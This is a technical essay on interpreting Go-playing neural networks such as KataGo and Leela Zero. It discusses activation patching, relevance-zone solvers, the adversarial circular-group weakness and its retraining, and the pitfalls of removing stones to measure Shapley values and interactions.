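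Patching has its own weaknesses. The patched network mixes numbers from two boards in a combination that no single board might produce, just as a masked position may be one no game would reach. The percentages also needn't add up to 100, because some parts of the network counteract others. In Leela Zero, for example, some late layers make the ladder move less likely even when there is no breaker.

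The main limitation is that Du measured only the policy output. The value output uses the same 40 layers, so it has access to the same information about the breaker, but the experiment doesn't show how much the estimate of who will win depends on that information.

Du examined the last steps of the value output and found that it takes evidence for each side from alternating points, in a checkerboard pattern. A strong signal at one point near the end of the network therefore may not relate to the stones at that point. Finding out whether the value output evaluates groups locally would require tracing the signal back through the earlier layers.

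### A proof that covers part of the board

Life-and-death problems offer a more exact test, because a solver can prove whether a group lives. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, examined a program that also works out which part of the board its proof depends on. (This Wu isn't KataGo's creator.)

Suppose White can make a group live. A set of points is a relevance zone if White can still do so with the same stones on those points and any arrangement of stones elsewhere. The whole board always qualifies, so the solver tries to find a smaller zone.

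The solver works backwards from the end of the fight. Once White's group is so safe that Black couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, the zone needs to cover only the points that make the group safe. On White's turn, one successful move is enough, so the solver keeps the zone of the position that move leads to. On Black's turn, White needs an answer to everything Black might try, so the solver combines the zones of those answers. It doesn't need to analyse Black's moves outside the zone separately, because White can respond to all of them in the same way.

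The researchers tested two versions of the solver on 106 problems from a well-known book by Cho Chikun, a leading professional. The version that stores zones and reuses them on later boards solved 83 within five minutes each, compared with 68 for the version that recognises only whole boards.

Relevance zones don't always match what people consider local. In one problem, the zone was long and narrow and included areas outside the book's diagram. In another, it was larger than necessary because the solver's proof contained a chase that Black didn't need. A zone therefore shows what one proof uses, which may be more than the group needs to survive.

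### A wrong judgement on consecutive boards

A small neural network guides the solver by suggesting moves and evaluating positions. Its values run from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one problem, Black can live by letting White capture several stones and then capturing some of White's stones. During this sequence, the network gave White a value of 0.99, and one move later it gave Black -0.61.

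Both numbers favour White, because -0.61 for Black is equivalent to 0.61 for White. The network became less confident, but it was wrong both times. If the values convert to probabilities in the usual way, White's chances fell from 99.5% to 80.5%, a change of 3.9 in log-odds. A deletion effect of that size would look like strong evidence that the network had detected a change in the group's status, but the correct answer was the same on both boards.

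In another problem, White lives by sacrificing three stones. After White's correct first move, the network's value for Black was 0.99, but search eventually lowered it to -0.95.

Shih and colleagues suggest that such sacrifices were too rare in the training data. If so, a network can misjudge a group even when its input includes all the nearby stones needed to judge it. But these errors are only weak evidence about KataGo, because this network has only five blocks and was trained on 2,946 life-and-death problems instead of whole games.

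### Using the zones to check masking

Stones outside a relevance zone provably don't affect whether a group can live, so removing them could provide an independent check on masking results. If a solved problem has ten such stones, the group can live on all 1,024 boards made by removing them in every combination. A perfect judge of life and death would give the same answer for each board, so all the AND and OR interactions among the ten stones would be zero. Any interactions among them in the network's judgement of the group would be errors. Lan and colleagues had no such proof for their added stones.

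The advantage score isn't a good measure for this test, since a stone outside the zone can still affect who wins the game. KataGo's ownership map at the group's points would be better, although a player might sensibly give up a group that could live in exchange for something bigger elsewhere. The simplest solution would be to choose boards where the group decides the game.

For stones inside the zone, the solver could work out the correct result for every masked board. At five minutes per board, 1,024 boards would take about 85 hours on one machine. Researchers could then compare the interactions in the correct results with those in the network's evaluations. If the correct results contained a large four-stone interaction that the evaluations lacked, researchers would know that the network had failed to capture something about the group, without having to ask players whether the shape made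 sense.

A large effect from masking stones outside the zone shows that the network relies on something irrelevant to the group's survival. Stones inside the zone may be irrelevant too, because the zones can be too large, so a large effect there doesn't show that the network relies on something relevant. Shih and colleagues didn't try masking stones outside the zone as a test, and neither did Zhou, Zheng and their colleagues in their two masking studies of KataGo.

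### Near-certain and wrong

A circular group forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. KataGo can evaluate such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it, even though an ordinary amateur would notice the danger.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that in games KataGo lost this way, it typically gave itself a more than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In log-odds, the estimate was at least 4.6 too high, even if the position is counted as even rather than lost. The opposing program's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly, so the positions weren't impossible for a neural network to judge.

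Search corrects some of these errors. The researchers tested KataGo on ten positions where it had its last chance to save the game. With 1,600 search steps, it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a correct move in eight. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion steps.

To find out whether the loop itself causes the error, the researchers compared nearly identical boards. They broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or left it open by moving one stone one point. They chose changes that preserved the liberties, the best moves and the life or death of every group, and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the boards very differently.

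Moving a stone is a better-controlled test than deleting one because both sides keep the same number of stones. The researchers also tried a similar change on a board where the loop was already broken. Two channels in the network's 26th layer, which had responded strongly to the loop on the other boards, showed nothing unusual on this one. The researchers did not conclude that these channels cause the error, because it may begin in earlier layers.

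A loop would give an unusual result in a ten-stone masking experiment. Suppose the ten chosen stones all belong to the loop, the network adds 5 to White's score when the loop is complete, and removing any stone breaks it. Only one of the 1,024 boards gets the extra 5, so the result is a single ten-stone AND interaction of 5. As in the eight-stone corner fight, the optional penalty on large sets would make this correct explanation harder to find. However, the researchers think KataGo probably treats some loops with one missing stone as complete, in which case deleting that stone would have little effect.

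### Counting the same thing twice

Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network passes information from stone to stone along a chain and can't detect when that information has returned to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. For example, in a ring of twelve stones with one liberty each, a running total would reach 12 after one lap and 24 after two.

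In a comment on Du's article, he recommended looking at eyes first. A group with many liberties can still die if the groups around it are stronger, but a group with two or more eyes is alive in practically every training game. If the network counts part of an eye several times, it should rate the group as almost certainly alive. Overcounted eyes would explain the extreme confidence better than overcounted liberties.

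If Wu is right, these errors are evidence that KataGo does keep track of groups, by combining local information along the chain with a method that works unless the chain forms a loop. The comparisons of almost identical boards fit this explanation because breaking the loop changed the evaluation while the real liberties stayed the same. However, they would also fit a network trained on too few loops to learn anything reliable about them. To test Wu's explanation directly, researchers would need to find the running count inside the network and show that it grows with each lap. Du proposed searching for the liberty-counting mechanism as future work.

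### Replacing the convolutions

Tseng and colleagues tested a related explanation, that KataGo's convolutional layers might encourage the network to learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive because they combine small neighbouring patches. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every layer can combine information from any part of the board. With enough search, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

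The transformer also misjudged circular groups. With 65,536 search steps per move, it lost 78% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it. Even the original opponent, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 steps.

The transformer's 16 layers may have been too few to follow a long loop. If so, smaller boards should help, but the program was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. It also misjudged a circular position that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

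Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions don't cause the weakness, and suspect the training method instead. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets circular groups, so its training does little to teach it how they differ from others. The experiment doesn't refute Wu's idea of repeated counting, because a transformer can also learn to pass information from neighbour to neighbour if that works in almost every training game. It shows that a network can make the same kind of error without convolutions, but it doesn't show that either network judges groups by a non-local method.

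A convolutional network trained with the same settings as the transformer became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust.

### Retraining on circular groups

In December 2022, Wu added problem positions containing circular groups to KataGo's training, and about 0.08% of training games started from them. He included contrasting examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. The added positions worked against the original opponent. Without search, KataGo's June 2022 network had lost every game to that opponent, while the May 2023 network lost 5.9%.

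But new opponents, each trained against a newer network, continued to win. These are the results when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move:

| KataGo network | Time spent training with circular positions | Games lost to the opponent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

The rise after May 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the opponents differed in how they trained and for how long.

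Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. Over nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent to beat the improved copy. After each round, KataGo usually beat the opponents it had already met, provided it used some search. The final opponent still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

All the opponents in these nine rounds exploited circular groups, but the loops differed in size, location and the stones they enclosed. A person who understands one loop can deal with the rest, but what KataGo learned about one kind of loop carried over poorly to others. This suggests that retraining taught it to recognise particular arrangements of stones more than a general rule about loops.

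Win rates are indirect evidence about the value output, since a game also depends on the policy output and the search. A more direct test would run the networks from before and after retraining on the same pairs of boards, one with a complete loop and one without. If retraining had taught KataGo a general rule, the difference between its evaluations of the two boards in a pair should shrink for new kinds of loops as well as for those in its training games.

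In 2025, Shih and colleagues still listed KataGo's vulnerability to such opponents as a known flaw in programs that learn by self-play, but they cited earlier studies and didn't test KataGo. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 evaluate circular groups.

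## What a masked position means to the network

Researchers have changed Go and chess positions in many ways, measured different outputs and judged the results by different standards:

| Study | Network or engine | Change | Output measured | Unit scored | Standard of judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | MiniGo | Remove one stone | Estimated result of each move | Stone | The researchers' own judgement | Ignores stones that help all moves equally |
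| Ling and colleagues | ELF OpenGo | Add the next move | Log-odds of winning | New stone with an older one | Players' labels and ratings | Favours nearby stones |
| Zhou and colleagues | KataGo | Remove any of ten stones | Log-odds of a White win | Set of stones | Professional co-authors | No comparison with random scores |
| Zheng and colleagues | KataGo | Remove any of ten stones | Log-odds of a White win | Coalition | Five hired players | No agreement rates for Go |
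| Lan and colleagues | Four Go programs | Add irrelevant stones | Win estimate, chosen move | Altered board | KataGo with search | Finds worst cases, not typical ones |
| Cerioli and colleagues | KataGo with a short search | Add a random stone | Ownership map | Link between areas | Robustness checks | Distance built into the links |
| *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* | KataGo | Recolour or move one or two stones | Win estimate | Circular group | Nearly identical boards | Doesn't locate the cause |
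| *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* | Leela Zero | Swap internal numbers between boards | Policy output | Channel | Known ladder results | Doesn't test the value output |
| Spinnato | Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero | Remove sets of pieces | Win probability | Piece | Familiar chess themes | Hand-picked examples |

In most of these studies, the network evaluated boards unlike those in its training games. An effect measured on such boards may reflect how the network judges real positions, or only how it responds to unusual ones.

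### Empty points carry information

Researchers hide a Go stone by replacing it with an empty point, much as they often blur part of a picture or paint it black. The empty point is a liberty for any stone next to it and may also be part of an eye. The diagram shows a living white group in a corner, where O is White, X is Black and a dot is an empty point.

```
3   X X X X X
2   O O O O X
1   . O . O X
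    A B C D E
```

The six white stones form one chain with eyes at A1 and C1. Removing the white stone at D1 raises the chain's liberties from two to three, but if the black stones are safe, Black can now kill the group by playing at D1. C1 is then no longer an eye, because Black can enter it from D1.

Removing B2 instead splits the chain into three pieces, and Black kills them by playing at B2. If Black moves next, the group needs all six stones to live, so even a perfect evaluator would show a large deletion effect for each stone.

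In Go, unlike in chess, masking never makes a legal position illegal. If removing a stone splits a chain, each remaining part borders the empty point, so no chain is left without a liberty. Legal play could reach any masked board if the players passed often enough, but strong players hardly ever pass in the middle of a fight.

### The player to move can change the interaction

Suppose B1 and D1 are the only chosen stones and the rest of the corner is background. White's score is 3 if the group lives and 0 if it dies.

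| Chosen stones on the board | Score with Black to move | Score with White to move |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and D1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only one of them | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With Black to move, White needs both stones, which gives an AND interaction of 3. With White to move, one stone is enough because White can put the other back, so the result is an OR interaction of 3. The stones are the same and the evaluations are perfect in both cases.

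Zhou and colleagues don't state which side was to move in their positions, or whether they kept it the same on all the masked boards. This matters because KataGo's input labels stones as the current player's or the opponent's. If two stones form an AND shape in one game and an OR shape in another, the difference could come from whose turn it was.

### KataGo's other inputs

Ladder results and liberty counts aren't the only facts that KataGo receives besides the stones. According to Wu, the network takes 18 yes-or-no values for each point and ten numbers for the game as a whole. Removing a stone can affect many of them:

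| Input | Possible effect of removing a stone |
|---|---|
| Stones with one, two or three liberties | Changes the liberty counts of nearby chains |
| Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago | Changes marks on distant stones |
| Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder | Adds or removes a suggested capture |
| "Pass-alive" areas, which stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes | Removes the mark from a living group |
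| Points where a rule against repetition forbids a move | Can leave a ban that no longer makes sense |
| The last five moves | Can leave a recorded move without its stone |

Komi is also an input, given from the current player's point of view, so an analyst who changes which player is to move also has to flip the sign of komi.

In the corner position, removing D1 raises the liberty count of the other five white stones from two to three, and they are no longer pass-alive. If researchers recalculate all the inputs, the measured effect includes the effect of the routines that compute them. If they delete only the stone, the network receives contradictory inputs, with White's corner still marked as pass-alive despite the gap.

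Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the real input is more complicated than a list of stones, but they treat it as one for simplicity. They don't explain how they set the other inputs. If they loaded each masked board with KataGo's normal software, it probably recalculated the liberties and ladders, but we still wouldn't know how they handled the recent moves.

The extra inputs matter to the network's strength. Wu trained a version without the hand-designed inputs and without two small adjustments for the end of the game. He estimates that the full version reached the same strength in about two thirds of the training time.

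The list comes from Wu's paper, and later networks may use different inputs. The description of *vibego-b7c106nbt*, a small network trained to imitate KataGo, refers to "KataGo v7" board inputs, which suggests several versions exist. Since Zhou and colleagues don't name their network, we can't be sure which inputs it received.

### What recent moves reveal

The record of recent moves can give a network information that the stones alone don't. KataGo's creator, quoted in the forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, explains that a search much stronger than the raw network chose the moves in training games, so recent moves give the network information about what the search found.

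This could distort a masking experiment even if every recently played stone stays on the board. Suppose White last played on the far side of the board because the corner group was already alive, and the analyst removes D1 but keeps the record. The network now receives a position with a weak corner group, along with evidence that a strong player saw no need to defend it. It may rate the group as safer than it would without the record, so the measured effect of deleting D1 would be too small.

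Lan and colleagues found that the record could change KataGo's choice of move. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a similar case in chess. Leela Chess Zero blundered its queen when Cooke's code supplied only the position, but castled safely when a standard chess interface also supplied the move history. This is a single position, and the program was searching about 2,000 positions per move, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

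KataGo's example settings file has an option that tries to stop "bad or bogus" move sequences from affecting its move predictions during analysis. The description mentions only move predictions, so it isn't clear whether the option would help with the value output.

MiniGo's inputs include the stones of each colour over the last eight moves (Google, 2018). If an analyst removes a stone only from the latest board, it appears to have vanished in the last turn, as if the opponent had captured it. Removing it from all eight boards avoids this, but the later moves may then make little sense.

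### How far training covers odd boards

KataGo's training games are more varied than ordinary games between strong players. Wu gave Black up to three free moves at the start of some games on a full-size board, and handicap games made up 5% of all games. In another 5%, KataGo considered a few random moves early on and played the best of them. In 2.5% of positions, it also tried an alternative move. Wu wanted the program to be useful for analysing amateur games, in which both sides make mistakes that KataGo wouldn't.

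The network was therefore trained on some positions with an imbalance between the colours. Handicap games made up 5% of all games, but in 90% of them KataGo adjusted the komi to compensate White for Black's extra stones. Only about 0.5% of all games gave Black extra stones without compensation, as happens when masking removes more white stones than black ones.

Handicap games never give White extra stones, but 386 of the 1,024 masked boards keep more of the chosen white stones than black ones. KataGo labels stones as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white, so it could apply what it learned about Black's extra stones to White's. However, White also gets komi, so the two situations aren't exactly symmetrical. Captures in ordinary games can also leave one side with more stones, but that side has usually spent moves surrounding the stones it captured.

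One-sided positions are also rarer in the training data than in the games. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo starts leaving some positions out of the training data. It keeps about 55% of them when the estimated chance is 2.5%, and 10% when it is practically zero. This may partly explain why the advantage score levels off on lopsided boards.

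A program that is strong in ordinary games can still misjudge other positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem so unusual that modern programs all failed to solve it. KataGo's developer therefore trained a version on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points to positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. The comment suggests that such networks learn many rules of thumb, which fail in some rare cases.

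Ladders show how the choice of training games can cause such failures. KataGo's creator, writing as lightvector, had earlier trained networks to predict human players' moves. Players usually start a ladder only if it works, so their games give a network few examples of failed ladders to learn from. Even when he supplied the correct ladder result as an input, the network sometimes predicted hopeless attempts to escape a ladder. He suspected that it had seen few examples of such situations because strong players rarely get into them.

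Removing stones breaks this link between a position and the reasons for the moves that produced it. If an analyst deletes the stone that made a ladder work, the ladder's other stones remain, although a strong player wouldn't have played them without that stone. A network that has learned to associate such stones with working ladders would change its evaluation too little after the deletion.

### The choice of stones sets the size of an interaction

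An analyst can choose five white and five black stones from a board with 20 of each in about 240 million ways, and the choice determines which interactions the analyst can find.

In the corner position with Black to move, the group lives only if all six white stones are present. Suppose the analyst chooses some of these stones and leaves the rest as background:

| White corner stones among those chosen | Resulting interaction |
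|---|---|
| One | A one-stone effect of 3 |
| Two | A two-stone AND interaction of 3 |
| Five | A five-stone AND interaction of 3 |

Every row uses the same network and position, so an analyst could report that the network relies on a single stone, a pair or a five-stone shape, depending only on the choice that differs between rows. With five stones of each colour, the experiment cannot show that the group depends on six white stones.

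The choice of the ten stones affects the claim that KataGo's interactions are mostly simple. If the stones are spread across the board, few of them will belong to the same group, so even a large group will appear only in small interactions. If they all come from one fight, larger interactions among its stones can appear.

Repeating the experiment with many random choices of stones would show how stable a result is. For example, two stones could have an interaction of 2 in 90 of the 100 choices that include them both, or in only 10, in which case the result would depend heavily on which other stones the analyst chose. A study would also need to report how many stones in each group were background.

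### Finding a faithful way to represent absence

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied what to put in place of a missing input. They call the replacement a baseline value. (The sparsity proof and the KataGo study came from the same group, but their Ren and Zhou are different people.) A poorly chosen baseline value may leave some of the old information in place or create a new pattern. For example, covering neighbouring parts of a picture with black squares may create what looks like a black line.

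Their main example is a function of two inputs:

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

At $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$, its value is $w$. The natural baselines are 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$, because setting either input to its baseline makes the product zero. With these baselines, the only effect is an AND interaction of $w$, and each input has a Shapley value of $w/2$.

If an analyst uses a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the same function gives different results:

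| Set of inputs | Effect with baselines 2 and 3 | Effect with baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | $2w$ |
| $x_p$ | 0 | $-4w$ |
| $x_q$ | 0 | $-3w$ |
| Both | $w$ | $6w$ |

The Shapley values become $-w$ for $x_p$ and 0 for $x_q$. The effects still add up to $w$, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. Ren and colleagues prove that for functions of this kind, $m$ wrong baselines can turn one pattern into up to $2^m$.

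They therefore look for the baselines that produce the fewest patterns, which they approximate by adjusting the baselines until effects involving few inputs are small. For images, they compare methods with a ratio $R$ (lower is better), which measures the total strength of patterns in masked images relative to the originals, after subtracting the strength found in random noise.

| How the missing parts were filled in | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
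|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| With average values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| By blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| With plausible values, given the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| With learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Filling parts of the digits with zeros produced stronger patterns than the full images did. The learned baselines did best on both sets, but each set had only 20 images. The comparison also favours them somewhat, because the researchers chose them to reduce pattern strength.

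Tests on functions with known answers are more convincing. On 100 randomly generated functions, the method found over 98% of the correct baselines. Each baseline was either 0 or 1, so guessing would get half of them right. On another set of functions, the method gave correct Shapley values for all inputs, compared with 83% when zeros were used as baselines and 66% when plausible values were used. However, the researchers worked out the correct answers using the same principle that the simplest explanation is the right one.

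### Learned baselines for Go stones

A learned baseline can set a pixel to any shade, including one that carries little information, but a Go point can hold only a black stone, a white stone or nothing. Setting its input to "half a stone" would create a board even stranger than a masked one, and liberties wouldn't be well defined.

One could restrict the method to real boards by replacing stones only with empty points or stones of the other colour. Ten stones with three possible states each would give 59,049 boards, about ten times as many as KataGo's network evaluated per game in Lan and colleagues' search for wrong predictions. That much computation would be manageable, but changing a stone's colour tests what happens if the opponent takes the point rather than if nobody plays there. It can also leave a chain without liberties.

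The AND-OR split already minimises the total size of the effects. If the researchers also chose the baselines that give the fewest patterns, a short list of interactions would be even weaker evidence that KataGo's evaluation is simple.

The tests on known functions apply better to Go. Researchers could train a small network on an artificial score for Go boards, such as 3 points whenever a particular group has two eyes, and then check whether masking finds the stones that determine the score. If the method failed this test, its results for KataGo would be hard to trust.

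### Hidden stones and missing stones

Removing a Go stone creates a different position, whereas covering part of a photograph only hides part of the scene. The value network's evaluation of the board without the stone is therefore a separate quantity from its average evaluation when we don't know whether the stone is there.

To estimate the average, an analyst would fill the hidden points with stones that are plausible given the rest of the board, then average the network's scores. Suppose that in the corner position with Black to move, 90% of plausible boards with the other five white stones also have a white stone at D1. If the group dies in the other 10%, the average score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Hiding the stone at D1 therefore changes the score by only 0.3, compared with 3 for removing it.

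Both numbers are correct. The 0.3 measures how much we learn from being told there is a stone at D1, which is little because the surrounding stones already make one likely. The 3 measures how much the evaluation depends on that stone. A study of whether KataGo relies on local groups needs the second measure, because plausible filling would hide the importance of the most predictable stones in a group.

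Filling masked points plausibly would avoid strange boards, but it would be difficult in Go. After the opening, few recorded games share the same position, so researchers would need another model to generate the stones, and its errors would affect the scores. They could instead return to the point where a player placed the stone, choose a different good move and let KataGo continue. That would produce natural positions, but the later moves would probably differ too, so researchers couldn't attribute the change in score to one stone.

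### The case for masking

Masking is a valid way to study how the network responds to changes in its input, even if the masked boards would never occur in a game. For example, if removing one of two stones changes KataGo's score only when the other is present, the network's calculation combines the two stones on those boards.

It is harder to infer from the masked boards how the network evaluates the original position. A network might evaluate the living corner group by recognising a familiar shape, but count stones instead when a gap breaks that shape. The masked boards would then mostly show how it counts stones, even though it evaluated the original board by recognising the shape.

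Ren and colleagues argue, however, that masked inputs that look strange to people don't necessarily create abnormal patterns inside a network. Go also has an advantage over images, because each point is empty in millions of the positions used to train the networks.

Spinnato points out that chess teachers also use masking when they advise students to imagine the board without a certain piece to see what that piece does. But he warns that real play from the position under study may never reach the altered boards, and he recommends treating his values as a teaching aid, not as instructions about which piece to move.

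The empty board is as natural a starting point for Shapley values in Go as the two lone kings are in chess. Almost every game starts from it, so a network should evaluate it well. But the ten-stone experiment starts from the background stones, which can form a lopsided, unfinished fight.

### Comparisons that keep the boards more natural

An analyst can preserve the difference between the numbers of white and black stones by always removing one stone of each color together. Ten stones form five such pairs, and keeping or removing each pair gives 32 boards. The stone counts on all of these boards are as consistent with whose turn it is as they were in the original position.

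The drawback of removing stones in pairs is that a large effect could come from either stone. There are 120 ways to pair five white stones with five black ones, but evaluating all of them requires only 252 different boards. If the stones acted independently, averaging over all the pairings would rank the white stones correctly, because each would be paired with every black stone equally often. If the stones interacted strongly, the average would be harder to interpret. Removing pairs can also still leave gaps in walls or eyes.

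Another option is to compare two stones of the same colour on boards that contain one or the other. The difference between their Shapley values depends only on such comparisons:

$$\phi(a)-\phi(b)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{a,b\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{a\})-v(T\cup\{b\})\bigr]$$

Both boards in the bracket have the same number of stones of each colour, so any part of the score that depends only on the count cancels out. Researchers can therefore compare two white stones without correcting for levelling-off. Some of the boards are still lopsided, and the network may judge them badly for other reasons. Researchers could check whether the result changes when they use only nearly balanced boards.

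Removing whole chains would avoid leaving fragments behind, and a board with a missing chain at least resembles one after a capture. Spinnato suggests grouping chess pieces to reduce the number of boards, and the same idea would make it possible to study larger Go positions. But always removing whole chains assumes that they are units, so the experiment can't test whether the network treats them that way.

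Researchers could reduce the influence of hand-designed inputs by repeating the experiment on Leela Zero, which doesn't have them. They would still have to decide how to handle its record of earlier boards, and could measure how much that choice matters by running each masked board with several versions of the record.

They could also let the program search from each masked board and compare the results with the raw network's. With 800 search steps per board, 1,024 boards would need roughly 820,000 network evaluations, so the comparison should be feasible for a few positions.
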